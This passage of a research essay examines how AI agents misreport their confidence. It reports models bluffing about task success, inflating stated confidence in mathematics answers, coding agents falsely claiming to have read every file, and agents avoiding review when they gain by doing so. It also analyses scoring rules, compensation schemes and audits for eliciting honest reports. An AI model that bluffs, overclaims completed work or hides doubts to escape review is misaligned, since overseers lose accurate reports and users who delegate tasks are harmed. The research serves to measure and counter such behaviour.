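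An artificial agent's situation differs from these games in ways that could make its reports more or less reliable. The students knew the true number, whereas an agent has to estimate its chance of success. The receiver in Cai and Wang's game also knew how far the sender's goals differed from their own, which most principals don't know about their agents. But a principal that uses the same agent thousands of times can learn what its evasive phrases have meant. The students couldn't do this because they met each partner only once.

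## Do language models misreport confidence when it pays?

Language models overstate their confidence when a prompt rewards them for it, but how they do so depends on the game. In one experiment, a model bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks. In another, most of the eight models exaggerated by such a consistent amount that a careful reader could work out the truth.

### A model that knows its odds

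Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, play the agent in the Confidence Game. In the prompt, they gave it the rules and payoffs, the user's current beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, δ (the weight on the present fee), and its true chance of success, which was 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. They also told the model that it was a strategic agent whose reports need not match the truth. Before choosing a report, it had to write down the fee it expected in each round after each possible report. The researchers combined 25 sets of beliefs with four values of δ, and in each of these 100 situations they asked for a report 20 times on an easy task and 20 times on a hard one.

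The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks and 98 percent of easy ones, so nearly all of its misreporting was bluffing. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations. The table compares its bluffing rates with the equilibrium rates for situations where the agent has a reputation to lose.

| Weight on the present fee (δ) | Robust reputation: model | Robust reputation: equilibrium | Fragile reputation: model | Fragile reputation: equilibrium |
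|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 0.45 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The close match for patient agents with a fragile reputation is partly luck. The equilibrium rates behind that 57 percent range from 14 to 93 percent, depending on what the user believes, while the model's rates stayed between about 52 and 62 percent. The model bluffed more once δ passed the myopia threshold of 0.46, as the theory predicts for a fragile reputation, but it made the same jump with a robust reputation, where patience should make no difference.

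The payoffs the model wrote down help explain its restraint. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model estimated the chance of acceptance at only 68 percent on average. When its reputation was robust, the next fee was safe, but the model expected to receive less than half of it. Its choices were consistent with these mistaken estimates. When its estimated payoff was higher for one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time. A model that predicted the user better would probably have bluffed more, at least when its reputation was robust.

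The bluffing rate also depends on the prompt. Arghal and colleagues tried six versions and discarded the results of the least detailed one, in which the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth. In the other five, the rate ranged from 56 percent, the headline figure, to 86 percent. When the researchers described the user as rational and asked only for a report, without the expected payoffs, the rate was 83 percent.

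### Mathematics questions

An agent doing a task usually has to estimate its own chance of success. To study this case, Arghal and colleagues asked the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions, each once plainly and once inside the game. The model could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Plain question | Inside the game |
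|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was 0.9 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but almost two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence. Nobody knows why the answers got worse. Accuracy still dropped when the researchers shortened the game prompt, lifted its limit on length, or removed its instruction to reason first. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole doubling to strategic misreporting.

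The fourth row is better evidence of a strategic change. In the game, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as when it answered plainly. More than half of the confidence levels it reported in the game were exactly 1, and 94 percent were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10 percent when it answered plainly.

If the answers were invoices, a principal with a threshold of 0.9 would pay every invoice reported at 0.9 or more without review. Its expected loss on each of those payments would be 26 with the model's reports inside the game and about 13 with its plain reports. Both losses exceed the 10 that a review costs.

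### What the bluffing costs the user

In the Confidence Game, a user gains an average of 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If 50 of 100 tasks are easy and every agent is honest, she delegates those 50 and gains 12.5 in total.

Now suppose that half the agents are strategic and bluff on 56 percent of hard tasks. A user who believes every high report also delegates 14 hard tasks, which lowers her payoff by 6.3, about half of her gain. Knowing the bluffing rate wouldn't help her, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to do better. A task with a high report now has a 70 percent chance of success, which is still above her cutoff of 60 percent, so her best choice is to keep accepting high reports.

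Knowing the bluffing rate does help when the agents are worse. If all of them are strategic and only 20 tasks in 100 are easy, a user who believes every high report ends up 15 worse off than with no agent. A user who knew the bluffing rate would stop delegating and avoid that loss, but would still miss the gain of 5 that honest reports would have brought.

Arghal and colleagues did this calculation over two rounds for all 100 situations. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68 percent of the gains that honest reports would have brought. Of that loss, 71 percent, or about 48 percent of the original gains, cannot be recovered by any user, however sophisticated. A user who knew both the bluffing rate and the true mix of agents would recover the rest of the loss, which is about 20 percent of the original gains.

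The unrecoverable share of the loss rises from 59 percent when one agent in ten is honest to 95 percent when nine in ten are. When most agents are honest, a report of high confidence is usually worth acting on, even for a user who knows that some such reports are bluffs.

The experiment measured only first-round reports, so these figures depend on the assumption that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also depend on the assumption that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less when its prompt called it less able.

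More capable agents would reduce the harm but not eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes them is better off without an agent unless at least 64 percent are able. Even when all of them are able, she loses 36 percent of the possible gains. A user can also be too sceptical. Once more than 73 percent of these strategic agents are able, a user who knows the bluffing rate but underestimates their ability earns less than one who believes everything, because she turns down too many easy tasks.

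The calculation assumes a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. In *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study of how 180 real users responded to an assistant's stated uncertainty. They argue that such statements are moves in a repeated game, because they teach users when to accept an answer and when to check it. According to Arghal and colleagues, participants checked more when they received feedback on every item and a score for their own decisions, and blind acceptance of wrong answers fell by about half. But the assistant in the pilot followed a fixed rule for signalling uncertainty, so the result can't show how an agent would change its reports once users became more careful. The participants also learned whether each answer was right, while the user in the Confidence Game learns this only about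 the tasks she delegates.

### Models that add their bias to the truth

Hasani Balyani and colleagues found much more revealing reports when they had eight language models play the uniform-quadratic game from the second section. They gave each model a number between 0 and 1, its bias b and both sides' payoffs, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. They repeated this with 200 numbers at each of five biases and with several prompts, making 39,569 calls in total.

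They then measured how much the messages revealed about the number, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.

| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

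The models became less informative as their bias grew, like the students in Cai and Wang's experiment. But the models still revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows.

Most messages were the true number plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of messages were within 0.002 of this sum. This is what Sobel calls puffery, since a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number.

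The receiver in this benchmark was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it subtracted that model's bias. A person who uses a model once and doesn't know its bias couldn't make that correction. The models exaggerated in much the same way whether the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty.

### Could the models have been vaguer?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tried telling the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and these often responded by naming a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The other four models almost never did.

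The reasoning models may have remembered the solution, since the formula for the boundaries is standard. To test this, the researchers overstated the number of intervals by two, giving the models a number that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, which suggests it was working out the answer. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 tended to use the false number and send labels such as "Interval 9", so it may only have been reproducing a pattern.

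An error in the researchers' software at first hid what the reasoning models could do. The software took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line relating those numbers to the true ones. This worked when the messages were plain numbers. After the hint, one message might be "Interval 7" and the next might give the range 0.51 to 0.74. The software treated 7 and 0.51 as values on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 named exact equilibrium intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the software detected only two intervals and calculated an information score of 0.17.

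The corrected version reads each format separately. It found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The researchers also added a direct search of the text for correct intervals, without statistical fitting, and fixed their original formula for counting intervals, which could never return more than two. A principal that relies on software to read its agents' reports could similarly mistake an informative message for babbling.

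The hint usually hurt the models that followed it, raising the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. When the receiver has already learned to undo the exaggeration, naming an interval only makes the message vaguer, which increases the sender's loss. Being open therefore also kept the models' losses lower, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that the benchmark can't show what the same models would do if vagueness reduced their loss.

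### Why one game produced bluffs and the other nearly the truth

The sender in the benchmark wants a response only slightly higher than the receiver does, and too high a response hurts both of them. The agent in the Confidence Game, by contrast, collects its fee whenever the user delegates, so on a hard task its interests directly conflict with the user's.

The number of responses available to the user also matters. In the Confidence Game, the user can only accept or refuse, so an agent with a hard task has to exaggerate its confidence enough to cross her cutoff, as the invoice agent does. She then can't distinguish the hard task from an easy one by subtracting any amount from the reported confidence. In the mathematics test, the model could report any number, but most of its reports were still exactly 1.

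Reputation should have reduced misreporting in the Confidence Game, so it can't explain why the game produced more misreporting than the benchmark. An agent that bluffs in the game risks losing its next fee, while the sender in the benchmark has no later round in which a bluff could hurt it.

Some of the difference may come from the models and prompts. The benchmark didn't include gpt-oss-120b, and only the Confidence Game's prompt told the model that it was strategic. Running the same models through both games would help separate these explanations.

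Experiments on promises also suggest that a model's honesty varies between games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models form a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had privately planned more than 90 percent of the breaches before making the announcement.

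An earlier study by some of the same researchers is weaker evidence. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke a public promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios. However, the researchers had assigned the promises instead of letting the models choose them, and some of the breaches left the group no worse off.

### Whose goal is it?

In both the Confidence Game and the benchmark, the researchers wrote the agent's goal into the prompt. A prompt that rewards a model for each delegation and calls it strategic is close to an instruction to bluff. The results therefore show how models act on an assigned goal, but not which goals, if any, they have without one being assigned.

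Assigned goals can still matter in practice because the companies that deploy a model write instructions for it that users may never see. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that it more often follows some instructions from the deploying company to state claims it knows to be false.

Training could also reward overstatement without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, that scores its answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that reward models often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. A language model trained on these scores will tend to sound more confident than it should.

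According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models carry well-calibrated information about their own accuracy in their internal activity, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. A model can thus have a good estimate of its chance of being right and report a different number even when nothing depends on the answer. This makes it harder to separate honest error from strategic overstatement, so to show that a misreport is strategic, researchers also need to see it change with the incentive. The mathematics test meets this condition for one model, because it compares answers to the same questions with and without the game.

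### Overstatement without an assigned motive

Coding agents often misdescribe their own work even when nobody has given them a reason to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to handle at once. The researchers compared the agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

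The agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27 percent, it didn't mention the gap, although the prompt had asked how it chose what to review. It admitted the gap in only 20 percent.

Models differed in how they misreported incomplete reviews. When Claude Opus 5 missed files, it falsely claimed a complete review 59 percent of the time and otherwise admitted the gap. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, but it left the gap out of its report in 66 percent. Grok-4.6's reports were therefore misleading more often, although counting only false claims would make it look far more honest.

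The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Skipping files at random would also lead agents to miss more defects, so this doesn't show that they avoided the files that mattered most.

Agents are also poor judges of whether their finished work succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent showed the largest gap, estimating an average 77 percent chance of success after finishing its tasks when only 22 percent of the attempts had succeeded. Agents were generally best calibrated when prompted to look for bugs in the work. Nothing in the study rewarded overconfidence, so a principal that finds an inflated report has reason to consider this kind of error before suspecting a hidden goal.

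Developers have found similar faults in their own models. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 everyday coding sessions with a near-final version of Mythos 5. The most frequent of six recurring faults, stating an unverified guess as fact, appeared 41 times. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's corresponding document for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI saw in coding work.

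### Escalation and stakes

None of these experiments tests whether a language model with a goal of its own will escalate harmless cases while acting alone on consequential ones, and nobody appears to have tested this elsewhere. Every task in the Confidence Game has the same value, and the benchmark has no option to escalate.

The closest test is DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, in which models chose between acting and escalating. In one part, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare the cost of an error with the cost of escalating, using examples in which an error was 2 to 50 times as costly. After training, the model made the right choice almost every time, including on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training. It escalated more readily when errors cost more, as an honest agent should.

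That result depended on the prompt telling the model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without this figure, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as escalating, so that the right confidence cutoff for escalating was 75 percent, the share fell to between 48 and 68 percent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it started from an overly optimistic estimate.

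The trained model also had nothing to gain from avoiding review. To test for selective escalation, researchers could keep this design and add a reward for acting alone that grows with the stakes. They would hold the stated chance of success at, say, 70 percent and make errors more serious across cases. If the model escalated less as the stakes rose, but no longer did so once the researchers removed the reward, that would be good evidence of selective escalation.

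Monitoring of models in use is a weaker check. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. This is some reassurance about blatant cases, but each of the five large payments that the invoice agent withheld from review would have looked routine to anyone who didn't already know the agent had doubts.

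## Can an agent be rewarded for accurate confidence when it also wants to avoid review?

A principal can reward accurate confidence reports even from an agent that dislikes review, but only if the principal knows how strong that dislike is. Otherwise, an agent whose chance of success is just below the review threshold will still overstate that chance.

### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule sets an agent's reward based on its report and what then happens. The rule is proper if the agent gets the highest expected reward by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives it a lower expected reward. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), for example, considers using such rules to reward members of a community for predicting whether a local borrower will repay a loan.

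The quadratic rule, or Brier score, is a common strictly proper rule. Suppose the invoice agent reports a chance r that a payment is right. The company charges it k(1 − r)² if the payment turns out right and kr² if it turns out wrong, where k sets the size of the charges. An agent that believes the chance is p expects to pay

p × k(1 − r)² + (1 − p) × kr² = k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent pays least by reporting r = p. Any other report costs it an extra k(r − p)² on average. With k = 100 and p = 0.7, an honest agent expects to pay 21, and one that reports 0.9 expects to pay 25. (The company can add a fixed fee to cover these charges without changing which report is best.)

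### The band below the cutoff

Now suppose that the company reviews every invoice reported below 0.9, and that escaping a review is worth B to the agent. An agent with p below 0.9 can escape by reporting exactly 0.9, which costs it k(0.9 − p)². It gains by doing so whenever

p > 0.9 − √(B/k)

With B = 1 and k = 100, √(B/k) is 0.1, so every agent whose actual confidence is between 0.8 and 0.9 reports 0.9. At p = 0.85, the agent loses 0.25 by exaggerating and gains 1. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that gain from acting without approval.

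A larger k narrows the band but never eliminates it, because the gain from escaping review stays at B while what the agent loses by exaggerating shrinks to zero as p approaches 0.9. The table assumes that B is 1 and that p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company's costs exclude what it pays or charges the agent.

| k | Agents that falsely report 0.9 | Company's expected cost per invoice | Charge for a wrong payment reported at 0.95 |
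|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 10.00 | 90 |
| 400 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 9.63 | 361 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 to 0.90 | 9.51 | 9,025 |

The company would pay 10 per invoice if it reviewed everything and 9.5 if it knew p, so the scored reports can save it at most 0.5 per invoice. They save nothing with k = 100 and nearly the full 0.5 with k = 10,000, but at the higher k the charge for a wrong payment can be ninety times what the mistake costs the company.

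### Moving the cutoff

The company can detect the exaggeration because, with k = 100, one report in ten would be exactly 0.9, a value honest agents would almost never report. But if it began reviewing those invoices, the agents would report 0.91 instead. The company has to raise the cutoff until an agent with p = 0.9 no longer gains by exaggerating to reach it.

With B = 1 and k = 100, that happens at a report of 1.0. An agent with 0.9 confidence would lose 100 × 0.1² = 1 by claiming certainty, which is what escaping the review is worth. Agents above 0.9 claim certainty, and those below it tell the truth. The company reviews exactly the invoices it wants to, as long as it understands that "certain" means "at least 90 percent".

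*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For any strictly proper score, if the agent's gain from escaping review isn't too large, there is a cutoff that sorts every case correctly. Under the quadratic rule, this cutoff is the principal's own threshold plus √(B/k), so with k = 400 it would be 0.95. The cutoff doesn't depend on how common doubtful cases are, whereas without a score, the credibility of the agent's reports depended on how p was distributed.

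The cutoff can be gradual. With k = 400, the chance of escaping review could rise steadily from 0 at a reported confidence of 0.925 to 1 at 0.95, and every agent would still end up on the right side of the cutoff. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a somewhat gentler slope leaves the principal only slightly worse off.

But moving the cutoff works only if the confidence scale has enough room above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the company can't move the cutoff far enough if B is more than k/100. If k were 50 and B were 1, an agent with confidence 0.9 would lose only 0.5 by claiming certainty. The company could then skip review for a random half of the invoices reported as certain. That would reduce the value of the claim to 0.5 and sort the agents correctly again, but the company would get only half of the possible saving.

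The problem is worst when the stakes are highest. For an invoice with stakes of 50, the review threshold is 0.998, so k would have to be at least 250,000 times B. A logarithmic score avoids the limit because its charge for a failure grows without bound as the report approaches certainty. With B = 1 and k = 100, it would put the cutoff for ordinary invoices at about 0.937. However, few agents could pay an unlimited charge.

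Moving the cutoff also leaves the reports inflated. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when a principal's only choice is which reports to approve, the rule that sorts cases best always makes some agents exaggerate. The exaggeration does no harm if the company uses the reports only to decide what to review. But if its accountants also added up the reported risks to decide how much to set aside for wrong payments, they would set aside too little.

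### Paying for reviews

The company can instead keep the cutoff at 0.9 and pay the agent an amount B for every invoice the company reviews. The agent then gains nothing by escaping review, so it has no motive to exaggerate. Only the score affects its choice of report, and it reports p honestly on every invoice.

With B = 1, the company would review nine invoices in ten and pay 0.9 per invoice, more than the 0.5 that honest reports save it. It could instead charge the agent 1 for every payment it leaves alone, or reduce the agent's fixed fee. The incentives are the same, because only the difference between the two cases matters. (Either way, a review now costs the company 11 instead of 10 compared with leaving the payment alone, so its own threshold falls slightly, to 0.89.)

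Both repairs require the company to know B, and B to be the same for every invoice. Suppose k is 100 and the company believes B is 1. The table shows the lowest chance of success at which the agent escapes review if B is actually higher.

| True value of B | Company moves the cutoff to 1.0 | Company pays 1 per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.895 | 0.868 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

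Paying for reviews is more fragile because any uncompensated benefit of avoiding review, however small, gives agents just below the cutoff a reason to overstate their confidence. If the company overestimates B, some agents above 0.9 understate their confidence to collect the payment.

The last row could describe selective escalation, where the agent gains more from escaping review as the stakes rise. A company that knew this could pay more when the stakes are higher, but an agent with a favoured supplier has good reason to hide how strong its preference is.

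### Boutilier's compensation rules

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the general form of payments that remove the motive to misreport. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback.

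Suppose the forecaster gains 5 if the mayor rents the hall. The mayor could pay her 5 whenever the forecast leads the mayor to choose the park instead. She then gets 5 either way, so she has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be accurate. Adding a strictly proper score gives her a reason to be accurate.

Boutilier calls the sum of the mayor's payment and the forecaster's private gain the net score. Honest reporting is optimal if and only if the net score is itself a proper scoring rule. Every payment rule that works therefore has the same form:

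payment = a proper score − the expert's own gain from the decision

The expert's gain can depend on the outcome as well as the decision. The agent in the first section loses 10 from a review and 25 from a wrong payment. To offset both losses, the company would reward it with 10 for each review and 25 for each unreviewed payment that went wrong. The second reward only offsets the reprimand for the mistake. The agent would still be penalized through the score, losing 90 for a wrong payment reported at 0.95 with k = 100.

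The expert also has to be willing to take part. If the forecaster thinks the mayor will rent the hall anyway, she may prefer to give no forecast and take the kickback. To be sure of her cooperation, the mayor has to offer at least as much as she would get from her favourite decision. Boutilier therefore advises principals to choose experts whose interests are similar to their own or small compared with their own, or who can't refuse, such as employees who are required to give a forecast.

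Suppose the principal knows each of the expert's possible gains only to within δ. Boutilier proves that the expert can then gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the principal always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Under the quadratic rule, these bounds limit the misreport to √(2δ/k) and √(δ/k) respectively. With δ = 0.1 and k = 100, the tighter limit is about 0.03. Because the limit is proportional to √δ, the principal has to know the gains four times as precisely to halve it.

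A misreport of that size harms the principal only if it changes the decision, which can happen only near the cutoff, where the two options are almost equally good. In the invoice example, the average loss would be at most 0.05 per invoice. Boutilier adds that only misreports around the cutoff need heavy penalties, which could make the scheme cheaper. A principal can also keep its cutoff secret, which weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it.

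### When the decision hides the outcome

The mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. But a lender that turns down a borrower never learns whether the borrower would have repaid, so nobody can score the forecast about that borrower.

When only the forecast for the chosen option is scored, an agent can lower its expected penalty by misreporting. Suppose a company has two ways to clear a backlog, with chances of success of 0.6 and 0.05, and will try whichever gets the better forecast. An agent that cares only about its quadratic score reports 0 for the first and, truthfully, 0.05 for the second. The company tries the second, which very likely fails, as the agent predicted. If the penalty is 100 times the squared error, the agent's expected penalty is 4.75, compared with 24 if it had reported both chances truthfully. Its false forecast goes untested because the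 company never tries the first method.

As Lovén and colleagues recount, Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no strictly proper pairing of a scoring rule and a decision rule exists in such settings. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule guarantees honest reports if the principal always picks the option with the best forecast. In the solution from Chen and co-authors (2014), the principal commits to trying every option with a nonzero probability and divides each score by the probability of the option it tried. If it tries the unfavoured option one time in a hundred, it multiplies that score by 100. Every forecast then counts fully on average, but the principal sometimes has to choose an option it thinks is worse.

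In the invoice example, the hidden outcomes are the wrong payments that nobody reviews. If the company can score only the invoices it reviews, an agent with p = 0.7 avoids an expected charge of 21 by reporting 0.95. This adds to its other reasons for avoiding review.

There is a simpler remedy when there is only one option to judge. Suppose B is 1 and the company rewards the agent with 10 only when a review finds that an escalated payment is wrong. Escalating is then worth 10 × (1 − p) − 1 to the agent, which is positive exactly when p is below 0.9. The company never has to see the outcome of an unreviewed payment. But an agent that can introduce errors into its own proposals could gain 9 from each one by escalating it.

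The company can also check a random sample of unreviewed payments without first having to make a worse decision. If k = 100 and the company checks one in 20 of these payments and multiplies the score by 20, the agent loses 1,805 when the company finds a wrong payment that the agent reported at 0.95.

An agent that cares only about its average payoff responds to this as if the company had checked everything. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that rules that are proper for such an agent may not be proper for a risk-averse one. Under the quadratic rule, the charges for success and failure get closer together as the report approaches 0.5, so a risk-averse agent will move its reports toward 0.5. A principal could adjust the payments to correct for this if it knew exactly how the agent felt about risk, but that is another private fact.

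### Audited pivot scoring

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, combine compensation with random checks for a setting in which several AI agents compete for attention. Each agent offers a contribution, such as a set of documents, and states its confidence that the contribution is relevant. A coordinator uses the two contributions with the highest reports. Under their rule, the audited pivot scoring mechanism, each agent's payment has four parts:

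- The coordinator deducts the benefit the agent gets from being chosen, as Boutilier's rule requires.
- It adds a quadratic score for the confidence report.
- It credits a chosen agent if its contribution proves relevant.
- It charges a chosen agent for the value that the other agents' contributions would have added without it, going by their reports.

The coordinator audits contributions at random, including those it didn't choose, and scales up the score and credit for the audited ones to make up for those it didn't check.

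The last two parts work like an auction. Suppose there is one place and the best rival reports 0.8. An agent that takes the place has 0.8 subtracted from its reward, and 1 added if its contribution is relevant. If the true chance of relevance is p, the agent expects to gain p − 0.8, so it benefits from displacing the rival only if p is above 0.8.

Zhou and colleagues tested how language models respond to these incentives, using 200 web-search questions and six agents, two each from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first gave an estimate with nothing at stake and then a report under stated payoffs. When the payoffs rewarded only being chosen, reported confidence rose by an average of 0.22 compared with asking again, and 96 percent of the agents that belonged below the cutoff claimed enough confidence to cross it. Adding a quadratic score reduced the rise to 0.07, but 52 percent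 still crossed.

In a second test, the models could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report without marking the best one.

| Payment rule | Average gap between report and first estimate | Agents wrongly crossing the cutoff | Questions on which the coordinator made the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Score plus Boutilier's deduction | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
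| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The score alone worked worse here than in the first test. The models may have been better at finding exaggerations that benefited them once they could see the payoffs, though the tests also differ in other ways.

With the models, Boutilier's simpler rule led to the right choice more often than the new mechanism. In theory, both make honest reporting optimal, and both always led to the right choice when a program that always chose the best report replaced the models. But when Zhou and colleagues added small errors to the program's payoff calculations, the new mechanism led to a wrong choice 11.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent under Boutilier's rule.

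The new mechanism also works better when the coordinator misjudges the benefit of being chosen. With an error of 5 percent, it produced the right choice 46.5 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent under Boutilier's rule. The band calculation helps explain the gap. If only the quadratic score discourages exaggeration, a leftover benefit of 0.05 makes it profitable for agents up to 0.22 below the cutoff in this setup. Adding the charge for displacing a rival shrinks that band to about 0.07, because the charge grows in proportion to the exaggeration rather than its square and so discourages small exaggerations much more.

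Still, even under the better rule, a 5 percent error in estimating an agent's private interests ruined more than half of the choices, and few principals could estimate those interests that accurately. Fewer audits also make the payments more erratic. With one contribution in ten audited, payments varied 15 times as much as with full auditing in the web-search task and 30 times as much in a second task, diagnosing database faults. The guarantee covers only benefits that the coordinator hands out and knows exactly. It doesn't cover collusion between agents or kickbacks from a supplier.

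### Is a training score a payment?

Training adjusts a language model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely, whether or not the model cares about the score. The model doesn't receive the score the way a clerk receives a bonus, which the clerk can want and change their behaviour to get.

The band calculation can still apply, because Lovén and colleagues' model doesn't require an agent that knows p and decides to lie. If training rewards both accuracy and permission to act alone, the highest-scoring behaviour includes some exaggeration, and training tends to move the model towards it. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for one mathematically convenient class of models, training can't settle on calibrated reports while any reward for acting alone remains. Their experiments tested a related process, in which a program generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.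 The results agreed with their predictions on three families of models.

In this case B and k are weights in the training reward, so the developer knows both. The developer can reduce B, or stop rewarding the model for acting alone. A company that buys the finished model can't change either weight. It can still move its cutoff, as Lovén and Tarkoma propose, but would have to estimate the ratio of the weights from the model's behaviour.

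The harder case is an agent that wants to avoid review for a reason that isn't in the training reward, such as favouring a supplier. The developer can't deduct B, the agent's benefit from avoiding review, because it doesn't know B exists. Even if it did, money might not compensate the agent. Lovén and Tarkoma observe that a principal can't charge an agent that has no budget and whose rewards were fixed during training.

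The score also usually stops when training ends. If the agent reported accurately only to earn the score, k is effectively zero after training and nothing limits the exaggeration. If training made accurate reporting a habit, or something the agent values for its own sake, its reports could stay accurate without a score. Good scores during training are consistent with either case.

Most users have even less influence than the developer. They can't score the agent and can only decide whether to give it the next task, like the user in the game that Arghal and colleagues model.

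## Can audits and penalties make reports honest?

Scoring rules can reward an accurate confidence report, but they don't apply when an agent pays a doubtful invoice without reporting its doubts. Audits can also cover such payments. When backed by a penalty, even rare audits can keep an agent honest about small matters, but stopping it from hiding large matters takes far more frequent audits.

### How often the principal has to check

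Suppose the invoice agent would gain G by paying a doubtful invoice without escalating it. With probability q, the company audits the payment before the money leaves. The audit stops the payment, so the agent loses its gain, and the company also imposes a penalty F. Concealment is therefore worth (1 − q)G − qF to the agent on average, while escalating is worth nothing. Concealment doesn't pay when

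qF ≥ (1 − q)G, or equivalently q ≥ G/(G + F)

Let F be 20, the value of the freedom the agent lost on discovery in the earlier example.

| Agent's gain from concealment | Audit rate needed if audits stop the payment | Audit rate needed if audits come afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 71% | no rate is enough |
| 200 | 91% | no rate is enough |

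If the audit comes after the money has gone, the agent keeps its gain, as in the earlier example.

A company that audits one in 20 unescalated payments will therefore get honest reports from an agent with 1 to gain, but will barely change the behavior of an agent with 50 to gain. To deter the second agent at the same audit rate, the penalty would have to be 950.

Audits deter misreporting more easily when the penalty is proportional to the offence. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, mention two real penalties. Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100, so the audit rate needed for deterrence rises with the toll. China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. At ten times, auditing one exporter in ten is enough to deter them, whatever the size of the shipment. Das and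 colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the principal.

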